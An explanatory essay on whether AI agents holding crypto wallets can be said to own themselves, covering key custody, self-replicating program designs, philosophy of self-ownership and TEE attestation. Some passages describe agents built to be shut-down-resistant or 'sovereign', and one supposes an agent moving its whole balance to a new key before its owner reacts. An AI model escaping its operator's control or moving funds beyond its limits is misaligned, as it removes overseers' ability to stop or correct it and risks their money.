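# AI Agents with Their Own Crypto Wallets, Tokens and Companies: Does Any of Them Own Itself?

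## Wallets, tokens and the claim that an AI owns itself

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions, such as posting, coding or paying, over many steps. Since 2024, developers have given some of these agents crypto wallets, and traders have bought and sold tokens launched in the agents' names. In a few projects, the agent also pays for the computer it runs on, and its makers describe it as an AI that owns itself. Every such agent has, or once had, an operator, the person or company that sets it up and runs it or pays for it. Saying that an agent owns itself amounts to saying that its operator has given up control of it.

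The claim that an AI owns itself arose around cryptocurrency because any person or program can open a blockchain account without revealing who is behind it.

### How a wallet works

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no company in charge. Ethereum, one of the largest, records the balance of each address. To get an address, a person or a program first generates a private key, a random number 64 hexadecimal characters long. There are roughly 10^77 possible keys, so guessing someone else's is practically impossible.

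The software then computes the public key, Q = dG, by adding a fixed point G on a particular elliptic curve to itself d times, where d is the private key. That takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from Q. To get the address, the software runs the public key through a hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, then keeps the last 20 bytes and puts "0x" in front. Creating an account this way costs nothing, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation, and all of it can be done offline.

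To spend from an account, the holder writes a transaction and signs it with the private key. Anyone can use the signature and the transaction to recover the public key, derive the address from it, and so confirm that the signer holds the key to that account, without seeing the private key. If a thief changes the amount or the recipient, the check fails. *Ethereum accounts* states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys." It uses "wallet" only for the app through which people use an account, but in discussions of AI agents the word usually means the address together with the key that can spend from it.

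*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an academic initiative on cryptocurrencies, gives an equally minimal account of ownership, in which owning a bitcoin means only being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. Neither account mentions a person. Banks must by law verify their customers, and software has no identity documents, but on a blockchain a program generates its own random number and the network accepts its signatures on the same terms as anyone else's.

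The law professor Shawn Bayern noted in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that trading software already moved enormous sums, but nobody thought of it as owning them because the accounts were in the names of people and companies. A Bitcoin account is in nobody's name, so software could "act as if it were conducting business on its own account". The "as if" matters because a private key is a number that a person can copy, so a human may still be able to empty the account.

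### One payment, from text to signature

Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, offers a wallet for AI agents on Base, a blockchain it built on Ethereum. One sample instruction in Base's *Wallet setup* is "Send 10 USDC to vitalik.eth". USDC is a stablecoin, a token that the company Circle issues and pegs to the US dollar.

A language model can only generate text, so the agent's software gives it the instruction and a list of tools it may call. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* lists seven, including send-usdc. To use this tool, the model generates structured text containing the tool's name, the amount and the recipient. Ordinary code then reads the text and runs the tool.

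The tool looks up the address behind the name vitalik.eth and, on a standard account, assembles a transaction. The transaction goes to the USDC contract, the program that keeps the USDC balances, rather than to the recipient's address. Its data field contains four bytes that select the contract's transfer function, the recipient's address, and the amount in millionths of a dollar (10,000,000 for ten dollars). The tool also adds a ceiling on the network fee and a counter, the nonce, which prevents the same payment from going through twice. The transaction is then signed with a private key, which in Coinbase's product stays in Coinbase's infrastructure and never enters the text that the model processes. The network's computers check the signature and the nonce, then run the contract's code, which lowers the sender's balance by ten dollars and raises the recipient's by the same amount.

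No human has to approve anything between the instruction and the transfer, and the instruction might come from another program. But a human opened the wallet by typing in a one-time code that Coinbase sent to an email address.

Agents can buy things from websites in much the same way. *SoK*, a review by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) of the security of agents that trade and pay, describes the x402 protocol, which Coinbase started. The agent requests a page or service, the server replies with the web's standard code 402 ("Payment Required") and machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The code dates from the early web, whose designers imagined browsers paying for content on the fly. According to Allen and colleagues, the scheme failed because people found it tiring to judge whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can make such decisions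 by applying a spending rule thousands of times a day.

### Contracts, tokens, memecoins and frameworks

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain at its own address. It has no private key. Its code alone determines what happens when somebody sends it a transaction. Nobody can rewrite that code once it is in place, but the author can write it to give a chosen address special powers.

A token is a smart contract that keeps a table of addresses and balances. Holding the key to an address does not always give full control of the tokens recorded there. Allen and colleagues point out that Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues a rival stablecoin, can and do freeze tokens when the authorities impose sanctions. An agent could therefore be unable to move its stablecoins even if no human had ever copied its key.

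A memecoin is a token whose price rests on a joke, an image or a personality. It usually gives holders no claim on revenue, and issuing one takes minutes. Buying a memecoin named after an agent often gives the buyer no stake in that agent.

Agent frameworks are ready-made software that connects a language model to tools, memory and accounts, so an operator needs to supply little more than instructions and credentials. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, links the model to blockchain transactions through plugins. GAME, the framework of the Virtuals Protocol platform, separates planning tasks from executing them. Mao and colleagues describe Virtuals as infrastructure for the "creation, co-ownership, tokenization, and monetization" of autonomous agents. If token buyers own shares in an agent, the agent does not wholly own itself.

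### An idea older than the agents

The idea of programs that support themselves predates the cryptocurrency that made it practical. On 12 January 1998, Adam Back proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space on which programs would pay their own way. His message, *autonomous agents* (Back, 1998), went to the cypherpunks mailing list, where programmers discussed cryptography and politics. The programs "could send back profits to their creators, or use the profits to self propagate". Back did not choose between the two, though the choice matters to the question of who owns such a program. He also worried that a well-funded agent might use its money to break into other people's machines.

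Back's programs had no form of money they could hold. Daniel Suarez avoided this problem in his 2006 thriller *Daemon* by giving a dead millionaire's program control of shell corporations. Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World* describes a program that "essentially owned itself" in the novel, and counts Bitcoin's arrival in 2009 as one step towards making such a program real.

In 2011 the user julz described software that supports itself with bitcoin on the main Bitcoin forum. In the same discussion, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell imagined a file-storage service with no staff (*StorJ*, 2011). A customer sends enough bitcoin for a day's hosting and one download, and the service deletes the file if the balance stays negative too long. The program uses its revenue to rent a second server and copies itself there.

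Maxwell's program cannot find new hosts by itself, so it pays people to help. Someone offers a script for loading the program onto a new hosting service and puts up the full cost of the new copy. The parent program tests the copy, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. If the copy stops paying or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the funds. Once a copy has proved itself, the parent repays the human investor with interest and "hands over control of the child to the child". Independence here means that the parent can no longer terminate the copy or take its money. Maxwell added that such programs could order their own incorporation through web forms, making their autonomy a legal fact too.

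Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer who also worked on Bitcoin, presented the idea to a wider public in a talk in August 2013. His example was a driverless taxi that no one owns. According to the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, the car would keep its profits low, hire programmers to improve its code, and pool surplus earnings with other cars to order new ones from a factory. Each new car would pay part of its profits to its "parents" until it had repaid what Hearn called a birth loan. A car that could no longer buy fuel would go bankrupt and be salvaged. Hearn proposed using bitcoin because its wallets are not restricted to people or organisations.

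Hearn called the self-owned car a thought experiment and was not building one. David Bailey, a car-industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that large fleets would out-compete self-owned cars through economies of scale, and Hearn also suspected that the big companies might win. Bayern's essay the following year described a possible legal form for such a car, a company with no members.

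Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* describes the agents in these early schemes as "merely dumb programs" that humans can easily scam. Language models partly addressed this weakness by letting a program read an offer, write a reply and choose its next step. The combination of language models and crypto became famous in October 2024, when traders bid up a memecoin promoted by Truth Terminal, a chatbot account that the developer Andy Ayrey had set up on the social network X. Other agents with tokens followed, including Luna, a virtual pop idol whose account paid prizes to followers from a wallet on Base.

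During 2025 and 2026 companies turned agent wallets into products, which they describe more soberly, assuring customers that the human remains the owner. Circle's *Agent wallets* states that "Users retain custody while agents operate in defined spending limits". *Agentic wallet contracts*, the documentation for an unaudited preview from the TON blockchain, describes a contract that stores the user's address as owner and gives the agent a separate key to act with.

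### Who says that agents own themselves

By contrast, introductory material for Ethereum's users lists "true asset ownership" among the advantages of blockchains for AI and states that digital assets are "fully owned by AI agents". The developer Conway Research uses bolder wording. Its open-source software *Automaton*, from early 2026, comes with a dictionary-style entry that defines an automaton as a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" and adds, "No human operator required."

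The same document explains how to start one. A setup wizard asks for a name, the creator's address and a "genesis prompt", the seed instruction that the creator writes. The creator has full audit rights over every change the program makes to its own code, and can top up its funds with a command-line tool. The definition holds only if "required" is read narrowly, to mean that nobody has to act once the program is running, though someone may still be able to. Developers' claims are the easiest kind to test, because developers tend to publish the code and instructions with them.

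Winklevoss Capital, the investment firm of two early and prominent Bitcoin investors, predicted about five years after Bitcoin's invention that self-driving cars and drones "will own themselves" and, if profitable, spawn children. People who hold a coin gain when others want it, and an independent machine makes a better story than a chatbot managed by a person. Promoters may well believe such claims, but their word is poor evidence about any particular agent.

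An agent's own statements are weak evidence that it owns itself. Conway Research has each automaton keep a file named SOUL.md, and presents this as the program "writing who it is becoming". But a language model generates text from its training and instructions, and one whose prompt describes a sovereign being will readily produce sentences about sovereignty. Most importantly, the agent has no way to detect whether its operator has kept a second copy of the private key.

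Allen and colleagues list the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the industry's misconceptions. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, which is acting on one's own perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from execution autonomy, which is a running program's resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet adds nothing to either. It automates payments, so a human doesn't have to approve each one, but programs can get that from ordinary financial companies as well. Bayern similarly conceded in 2014 that a bank that recognised customers by passcode alone would serve software just as well. According to the survey, blockchains do offer neutrality, since they can treat a payment from a program the same as one from a person.

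A wallet alone does not prove that an agent is independent. But some developers have combined the wallet with sealed hardware, with revenue meant to cover the agent's own bills, or with a company that has no members. Any of these might remove a power that humans would keep if the agent had only a wallet. A human operator may be able to spend an agent's money, take its proceeds, cut its funding, stop it, instruct it or hold legal title to it. For each agent that someone has called self-owning, the question is which of these powers humans kept.

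## What it would mean for an AI to own itself

Philosophers wrote about self-ownership long before anyone applied the phrase to software, and they meant more by it than having money. John Locke wrote in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that "every man has a property in his own person", and he derived the ownership of things from this. A man's labour belongs to him because his body does, so when he gathers apples that nature left in common, he mixes his labour with them and they become his, as long as he leaves enough for others. On this theory, a program's earnings would belong to it only if it already owned itself. The crypto slogans reverse this order by treating a program's earnings as grounds for saying that it owns itself.

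These rights are moral, and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne points out in *Self-ownership* that they do not depend on legal recognition. In *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, he argues that legal slavery was such a great injustice because the slaves still morally owned themselves. A being could therefore own itself morally while legally belonging to someone else.

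The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* lists five rights of self-ownership: to control how others use one's person, to transfer that control, to keep these rights unless one consents to lose them, to receive compensation for violations, and to enforce these rights. Robert Nozick concluded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when the state taxes people's earnings to redistribute them, it directs part of their labour to ends they did not choose, and so claims something like ownership in them.

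G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Nozick, gave self-ownership its standard definition. The encyclopedia article *Self ownership* quotes his statement of the libertarian principle that each person has "full and exclusive rights of control and use" over herself and her powers. Cohen read self-ownership as the foundation of Nozick's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this reading because Nozick uses the term only once in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

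Cohen also argued that self-ownership can be empty. He imagined two people, Able and Infirm, who each own themselves but jointly own everything else, so neither may use anything without the other's consent. Able can work and Infirm cannot, but Able's ownership of himself is a formality because he cannot even dig a field unless Infirm agrees. An AI agent that fully owned itself would be in Able's position if somebody else decided whether it got a server to run on.

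The usual reference on ownership in general is a 1961 essay by the Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré, who was internationally known for his work on ownership and Roman law (Hodgson 2012, *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)*). Honoré listed eleven "incidents", the rights and duties that normally come with owning a thing. An owner may possess it, use it, manage it and take the income from it. The owner also has the right to its capital, which means they may sell, consume or destroy it. The remaining incidents are security against expropriation, the ability to leave the thing to heirs, the absence of a time limit, a duty not to use it harmfully, liability to have creditors seize it, and residuarity, which means that lesser rights return to the owner when they lapse. For example, a tenant possesses and uses a house, but those rights return to the landlord when the lease ends.

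*Self-Ownership and the Limits of Libertarianism* applies Honoré's list to persons and singles out four "control incidents": use, exclusion of others, transfer, and immunity from expropriation.

### Having money, having no owner, and owning oneself

The slogans about self-owning AI confuse four conditions. An agent controls assets if it can move or use them. It legally owns assets if it has rights in them that a court would enforce. It has no owner if nobody has such rights over it. It owns itself if it has the rights over itself that an owner has over a thing, above all the right to exclude others from control. An agent could meet any of the first three conditions without owning itself.

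Roman slavery routinely separated control of money from ownership of oneself. A slave in business almost always had a peculium, which *The Slave as Man* (W. W. Buckland, 2010 reissue) describes as a fund that masters allowed slaves to hold and, within limits, to deal with as owners. People spoke of it as the slave's property, and it made trading with him more or less safe because a creditor could sue the master up to the fund's value. In law, though, the master owned all of it because, as the jurist Gaius wrote, a person in another's power "can hold nothing for himself".

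Some Roman slaves paid for their freedom. The Digest, the Emperor Justinian's collection of legal writings, describes a slave who paid his master the agreed price, but the master died before freeing him. The slave became free under his master's will, not through the payment, and then asked the jurist Alfenus Varus whether he could have his money back. Slaves were people whom the law wronged, and the comparison with software extends only to the legal structure, in which a slave could run a business with a fund treated as his while another man owned both him and the fund.

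A charitable trust has no owner in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't govern itself. Its trustees hold legal title to the assets but must use them, and any income, for the charity's purpose. Nobody can sell the charity and keep the proceeds. The trustees make every decision, though, and a court can replace them. Many charities are instead companies, which own assets in their own names, but directors run them. Similarly, someone may still control an AI agent even if no one profits from it.

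An abandoned program could have no owner and still not own itself. If the operator of a trading bot dies without telling anyone about it, the bot may go on trading until its prepaid hosting runs out, controlling coins and taking orders from nobody. In law the coins probably belong to the operator's heirs, even if they don't know the coins exist. If the heirs learn of the bot and formally renounce everything, it may have no owner, but that would leave it less protected. Under Roman law, the first person to seize an ownerless thing, such as a wild animal, acquired it. Anyone who found the server could copy the key or delete the program without infringing an owner's rights, whereas a program that owned itself would have the right to keep others out.

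### A forest that was to buy itself

The most carefully worked-out plan for a self-owning thing concerned a forest. *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) described terra0, an art project that began in a class at the Berlin University of the Arts. Under the plan, its founders buy some woodland and sign it over to a "non-human actor", a representation of the forest in a smart contract. In exchange they get tokens that work like loan certificates. The contract sells licences to fell trees, and the buyers do the cutting.

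Every six months, a program outside the blockchain analyses satellite pictures to estimate the number, age and condition of the trees. An oracle, a service that copies outside data onto a blockchain, passes the results to the contract, which calculates how much wood it can sell without shrinking the forest. The contract uses the revenue to buy back the founders' tokens. Once the founders have none left, the forest is "sole shareholder of its own economic unit" and can spend its income on more land.

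Seidler and colleagues gave a simplified calculation. A hectare of spruce costs about €10,000 and yields up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year, which at €30 each brings in €300, so the forest pays for itself in about 33 years. They noted that this ignores the rising value of the trees as they age, but it also ignores interest, tax and the cost of the satellite pictures. The income is 3% of the purchase price, so if the lenders charged 3% interest, it would take up the full €300 every year and leave nothing to retire tokens.

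The paper uses "owns itself" for two different events. The forest supposedly owns itself as soon as the founders sign over the land, though it is in debt to them, but it is also supposed to "buy itself" decades later by paying off the tokens. The first event concerns legal title and the second, who has a claim on the proceeds. Neither determines who gives the instructions. In the simplest version, the only one the paper sets out in detail, the founders have to adjust the program by hand from outside the blockchain. The paper lists seven criteria for an autonomous agent and says this version meets three.

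The legal title is doubtful too, since a land registry requires an owner with legal capacity, which a smart contract lacks. Seidler and colleagues placed the project in a "legal grey area". Hampshire explained in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Terra0* (2016) that the group wanted an institution behind it in case legal issues came up. In The Elysian's *a self governing forest by terra0*, Seidler said that one of the first questions people ask is what a forest that owns itself would do if someone cut down a tree. The right to exclude others is central to ownership, but it means little unless somebody can enforce it, and a forest has to rely on people for that. According to the LAS Art Foundation, a later terra0 project revised the concept to acknowledge the humans who care and advocate for the forest.

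The paper cited New Zealand's Whanganui River as a precedent. Parliament made the river a legal person in 2017, after a settlement with the Whanganui iwi, the Māori people of the river, though the paper wrongly stated that a court had granted it a person's rights. The same act transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to that legal person and created an office, shared by two people, to act in its name. This is about as close as anything non-human has come to owning itself in law, and it took a statute and human representatives.

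### From the key to the self

Seidler and colleagues also spelled out the reasoning that promoters of AI agents usually leave implicit. Blockchains, they wrote, let non-human actors "administer capital and therefore to claim the right to property", and one would assume that whatever has property rights is entitled to personal rights as well. Applied to an AI agent, the argument is that it holds the key, so it owns the money, so it owns itself. It needs four premises:

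1. The agent holds the private key to a wallet.
2. Whoever holds the key can spend the money.
3. Whoever can spend the money owns it.
4. Whoever owns money owns itself.

Often the agent does not hold the key, or holds it only in a loose sense. Coinbase, for example, keeps the keys to its agent wallets. Other agents run on a server whose administrator can read the key file. The argument requires that the agent alone hold the key, and somebody has to establish that case by case.

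That a key holder can spend the money is nearly always true, apart from tokens such as USDC that the issuer can freeze.

An AI agent's ability to spend money doesn't prove that it owns the money. A thief with a stolen key can spend the coins, but a court will still order him to return them. An employee with a company card can spend money that belongs to the company. Bayern quoted the standard American restatement of agency law, under which computer programs "are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, a payment made by an AI agent is a payment by the person using it.

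Even if a court accepted all the earlier premises, the last would fail, because owning assets is not the same as owning oneself. A subsidiary owns its factory and bank balance but is itself owned by its parent company, while a person with no money owns himself as fully as anyone else.

The argument can't be repaired just by having the agent use its money to buy itself, as terra0's forest was meant to do, because a purchase also needs a seller who gives up the thing and a buyer who can hold title. A Roman slave who had already paid for his freedom still had to wait for his master to grant it. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that buys back all its own shares, but it avoids this problem only because the law already treats a company as a person.

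The best reply is that legal title matters only where a court can enforce it. Bayern observed that software can hide its location fairly well, so a program that earns and spends only cryptocurrency, and buys and sells only digital services, might be hard to shut down. If no one can find the program, a judgment that its coins belong to someone else has no effect, and only control of the coins matters.

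This reply has considerable merit. For predicting what an agent will do next week, it is more useful to know who can spend its money, stop it and instruct it than who holds legal title. But if control amounts to ownership, an operator who kept a copy of the key owns the money as much as the agent does, and so would a hacker who copied it. Kant argued that an apple is mine only if I can still call it mine when I am no longer holding it. If ownership were only control, the agent would have no grounds for complaint when someone stronger took its money. Courts also have more reach than the reply assumes. They can find programmers and hosting companies, and Bayern himself suggested enforcing judgments by breaking into the system and seizing the keys.

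Another way to defend the claim that an AI owns itself would be to argue that some AI systems have moral rights over themselves, as Locke thought people do. If they did, they would have those rights even without money, and an operator's powers over such a system would wrong it, not show that it doesn't own itself. This defence would need an argument about what kind of being the system is, and having a wallet is not evidence of that.

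### Which part is the self?

The argument from the key also assumes that "it" means the same thing in every line. A human's body, memory and will are joined, so Locke never had to ask which of them owned the others. An agent's parts can be separated. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are often on the servers of a company that also runs them for thousands of other customers. The operator wrote the prompt, the memory is a set of files that a cloud host may store, and a wallet provider may hold the key.

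If the self is the weights, thousands of agents share one self, and none of them can own it without owning the rest. If it is the prompt and the memory, anyone with access can copy it in seconds, and both copies have an equally good claim to be the original. If both copies also have the key, either can spend the whole balance and neither can stop the other from doing so. Identifying the self with the key is also odd, because an agent that moved its savings to a new address for safety would become a different agent.

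Perhaps the self is the whole combination, which continues through gradual change, as people do. Then someone has to decide which changes it survives. When a provider retires a model and the operator plugs in a successor, in practice the operator decides that it is the same agent by keeping the name and the account. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, addresses part of the problem by computing a small network's weights from its private key, but whoever runs the host machine can still halt or seize the agent.

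The ability to edit an agent undermines one of the traditional protections of self-ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some libertarians argue that a person cannot sell himself into slavery because no one else can control his will, while others disagree. But whoever can edit a language model agent's prompt controls whatever it has in place of a will, and the agent may not be able to tell that anything has changed.

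### Six powers, in degrees

Ownership of an agent is easier to examine if we break it into the powers an operator may keep. Most of these powers correspond to incidents on Honoré's list.

| Operator's power | Nearest incident of ownership | Evidence that the operator gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the agent's money | Possession and capital of the funds | No human can use, copy or replace the key |
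| Take its proceeds | Income | No revenue, fees or tokens flow to the operator |
| Cut its funding | None; this is Able's dependence on Infirm | The agent's revenue covers its running costs |
| Stop it | Capital, which includes the freedom to destroy | The people hosting it cannot shut it down |
| Instruct it | Management | No one can change its prompt, model or code from outside |
| Hold legal title to it | Security, inheritance, residuarity | No person or company has a claim that a court would uphold |

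A power counts if the operator could use it, even if they never do. Someone who has not touched an agent for a year but still has the server password can stop it. If an operator presents an agent as independent while a human keeps any of the six powers, the independence is symbolic.

An AI agent can be partly independent, because its operator can give up some powers over it and keep others. Becker's *Property Rights* makes the general point that a person may own things in several overlapping but distinct senses. An operator could give the agent control of its money but keep the ability to shut it down, or give up the proceeds but keep writing the prompts. The number of powers given up doesn't measure independence, though. Becker thinks only the right to the capital, which includes the power to destroy a thing, seems able to amount to a kind of ownership by itself. This suggests that the power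 to destroy an agent outweighs a claim on its fees. The powers also affect one another, since an operator who can rewrite the instructions can usually take the money by telling the agent to send it.

When an operator gives up a power over an agent, the agent does not automatically gain it. The power may go to a hosting company, a wallet provider or the holders of a token, as terra0's debt would have gone to anyone who bought in, or it may go to nobody. If no human had any of the six powers over an agent, it would be independent, but like the abandoned trading bot it might still have no rights against the next person who found its server.

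## Who can spend the agent's money

An operator gives up the power to spend an agent's money only if no human can use, copy or replace the agent's private key. Custody is the arrangement that determines who can do these things. An operator who cannot see the key may still be able to cancel it and take the money back.

### A key on the operator's server

In the simplest arrangement, the operator generates a private key and saves it on the server where the agent runs. When the agent decides to pay, its software reads the key and signs the transaction. *Wallet Types*, in Coinbase's older developer documentation, lists this as a "1-of-1" wallet. Setting one up takes a few seconds, and the developer has to store the key.

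The agent's software can sign payments with its key, but the operator, a colleague with the server password, or a hacker who breaks in can copy that key and spend the money from another computer, even if the agent is switched off. Nobody can replace the key of a standard account, because the account's address derives from it. An operator who fears a leak has to move the money to a new address before a thief does.

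Outsiders can't tell which of these people has used the key. A blockchain records that a valid signature arrived, and the operator's signature looks the same as the agent's. Nous Research, an AI company, raised this problem in October 2024 when it introduced its agent TEE_HEE. Its example was Truth Terminal, whose creator held the same passwords and private key as the agent. He might never have interfered, but nobody could verify that. A promise to forget the key would not have helped, since people cannot forget a secret on purpose, let alone prove that they have.

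Coinbase's older documentation also describes a "2-of-2" wallet, which splits the key into one share for Coinbase and one for the developer. Multi-party computation lets the two sign together without combining their shares. A thief would have to steal both. The agent is no more independent, though, because humans control both shares.

### A key that a wallet company holds

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. Reppel and Nickerson (2026) wrote in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that agents lacked "the ability to hold and manage money independently" and that the product would give it to them. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the guide to the product's command-line tool, lists a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent" among the features. But Coinbase keeps the private key, and the agent never has access to it.

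"Self-custody" usually means that people hold their own keys. Coinbase uses it here more narrowly, to mean that the company cannot access the key either.

Coinbase ties each wallet to the email address that receives its login code. According to *authenticate wallet*, Coinbase's instructions for agents, an agent with access to email can log in by itself, while one without it has to ask "your human" for an address and the code. Anyone who can read the mailbox can presumably log in to the wallet, so an agent could keep humans out of its money only if no human could open its mailbox.

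Coinbase's *Security* explains how the company signs a payment:

1. A request arrives with a signature from a wallet credential. This is a second private key, which authorises requests but cannot itself move coins. When people log in to a wallet, their own device generates a temporary credential. Developers who run wallets from a server manage a longer-lasting one.
2. Coinbase's servers check the request and pass it to an enclave, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed area of a processor. The enclave has no permanent storage and no way for an administrator to log in, and a single channel connects it to the outside.
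3. The enclave verifies the credential's signature, decrypts the wallet's private key and signs the transaction.
4. The signed transaction goes back through the same channel.

Coinbase says that neither its own staff nor Amazon's can reach the private key. But the enclave signs for whoever holds the credential, so a person can spend the money without seeing the key. A developer who loses a credential can delete it on Coinbase's website and create another, and the wallet keeps the same key and balance. Whoever controls the developer's login therefore controls the money. Coinbase also says, of its non-custodial wallets in general, that users can export their keys. If that applies to Agentic Wallets, the human can copy the key itself.

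The operator can cap what the agent spends per session and per transaction. Coinbase screens every transfer against the US government's sanctions list and blocks transfers to listed addresses before they reach the blockchain. It also blocks payments that its risk checks flag. The blockchain treats programs and people alike, but that doesn't help an agent whose payment Coinbase refuses.

MetaMask, which makes a popular crypto wallet, also keeps agents' keys on its servers inside a TEE. It tells its human customers that this way "agents can't access your main wallet. You retain self-custody." MetaMask's *design server wallets* recommends daily spending limits, lists of approved contracts and tokens, a trial run of each transaction before signing, and a second confirmation from a human when something looks unusual.

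Such rules work only if the agent cannot get around whatever enforces them. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol under which agents are "economically capable but never economically sovereign". Every payment first goes through eight checks on such things as its size, the time of day, the recipient and the remaining budget. A payment that fails any check goes to the human's phone or browser for approval, and raising a limit requires a fingerprint or similar confirmation. The human can freeze any agent, and each agent's key is derived from the human's master key.

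Wang concedes that the guarantee fails if the agent can call the signing function directly. A hijacked agent might also misdescribe a transaction, for instance by presenting a large transfer as a small one. The signing software must therefore read the transaction itself and refuse to sign a bare hash whose contents it cannot check. Wang presents the benefits as hypotheses to test, including that the checks would automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while holding up at most 5% of legitimate ones.

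A later Coinbase product does not require a separate wallet. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026) reports that users connect an existing Coinbase account, and the agent trades from either an isolated portfolio or the user's main balance.

### Two keys to one contract

A smart contract can hold money and decide which signatures to accept. That allows an arrangement in which the agent and the human have different keys to the same wallet. TON, the blockchain whose agent wallets are still an unaudited preview, sets one up as follows:

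1. The agent generates a pair of keys and stores the private one on the computer it runs on.
2. The user creates the wallet contract from their own TON wallet, giving it the agent's public key and their own address as owner.
3. The contract checks that the request came from the owner's address. If it did not, the wallet stays inactive, so that nobody can create wallets in another person's name.
4. The agent receives the address of the new wallet and can sign transactions from it.

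TON calls the agent's key the "operator key", which is confusing because "operator" usually means the person running the agent, who holds the other key.

While the agent's key is active, the agent fully controls the wallet's balance. TON advises users to deposit only what they are prepared to lose, because a misbehaving agent could spend everything before the owner reacts. The owner can withdraw the funds at any time, replace the agent's key, or set the key to zero so that the contract no longer accepts the agent's signature. The contract stores the key as data, so the owner can replace it without moving the money.

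Coinbase's limits block a payment before it goes through, whereas the owner of a TON wallet has to notice a problem and act in time. Before the owner acts, an agent could generate a new key and send the whole balance to the new address. The owner's control over the old wallet would then be useless. But the new key would still be on a computer that somebody runs, and that person could copy it.

An owner might try to free such an agent by destroying the owner's key, but nobody else could verify that no copy remained. Nous Research saw the same problem in a promise to forget.

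### A key that no human has seen

A program inside a TEE can generate its own private key and sign payments with it, and the key never leaves the TEE. Coinbase's enclave does this too, but it signs at the request of a logged-in user outside it. To remove human control over payments, a developer has to put the agent's own program inside the TEE and give nobody a login.

Allen and colleagues distinguish three guarantees that a trusted computer may offer. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the program, confidentiality means its secrets stay secret, and availability means it keeps running. They say that TEEs provide integrity and confidentiality, "with important provisos", and that blockchains provide availability. A TEE can stop a machine's owner from reading a key, but the owner can still switch off the machine.

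The four arrangements compare as follows.

| Where the key is | Who can sign | Who can copy the key | Who can replace the key | Who can block a payment | Who can withdraw the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the operator's server | The agent, and anyone who can read the file | Anyone who can read the file | Nobody; the money must move to a new address | The operator, by stopping the agent, but not against someone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |
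| With a wallet company, under spending rules | The company's enclave, for whoever has the login | Nobody at the company, by its own account; the user, if it allows export | The account holder can replace the login credential | The human, through limits; the company, through screening | Whoever has the login, within the rules |
| In a contract with two keys | The agent, until the owner cancels its key | Whoever runs the agent's computer can copy the agent's key | The owner | The owner, if they act in time | The owner at any time; the agent while its key is active |
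| Generated inside a TEE that runs the agent | The program in the TEE | Nobody, if the hardware holds and the code never releases it | Nobody, unless the code allows it | Whoever runs the machine, by switching it off | The program, as its code allows |

In all four cases, the issuer of a token such as USDC can also freeze it. Only keeping the key inside a TEE could prevent every human from spending the agent's money, and the developer still has to convince outsiders that it does.

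### What an attestation proves

The evidence is an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. Changing even one character of the program changes the hash, so the hash can identify the exact software.

TEE_HEE ran on Intel's version of a TEE, which can isolate a whole virtual machine. Nous Research lists four important parts of its attestation: a hash of the virtual machine, a field for data the program chooses to add, a description of the hardware configuration, and the chain of signatures leading to Intel.

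Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* explains how to check the rest of the software. Phala, the company behind Dstack, the system that TEE_HEE ran on, has an interest in the result, but anyone can repeat the calculation. The processor keeps a log in a register that starts at zero. For each new entry x, it joins the entry to the register's current value M and hashes the two together:

M(0) = 0, M(i) = SHA-384( M(i−1) ‖ x(i) )

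The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other. TEE_HEE's log had three entries, identifying the file system, the application and a security certificate. Anyone can run the published entries through the formula and compare the final value with the one that Intel's hardware signed. If someone had altered, dropped or reordered an entry, the values would differ.

The application entry was a hash of a configuration file that named the exact program to load. The file also contained passwords for outside services, so the team could not publish it. Phala solved this with a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the measured hash names the right program. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

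An attestation of this kind can show that a particular program was running inside a genuine TEE. If the program generates its own key and puts the matching public key or account name in the attestation's field for added data, the attestation also links the program to the account. This evidence has several limits.

A valid attestation does not make the program trustworthy. A program that sent its private key to its author would produce an equally valid one. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces the program with the measured hash. Phala admitted that outsiders could not yet rebuild TEE_HEE's base system from source and get an identical copy, so they had to download the finished version and inspect that. In the attestation Phala decoded, two of the three registers meant to describe how the machine started up are all zeros, the value that Phala's own code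 gives to an empty log. Phala does not explain the zeros. The attestation's first field may cover the same software, since Nous Research describes it as a hash of the whole virtual machine.

An attestation also describes the program at only one moment. If the system lets a developer install a new version and pass the old secrets to it, the developer can write one that pays them. Control of the money then depends on who may approve an update, which readers can learn only from the code and how the developers deployed it.

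Somebody also has to run the machine that hosts the agent. Nous Research said that TEE_HEE's virtual machine had no administrator login and that nobody could influence it "except by stopping the VM entirely".

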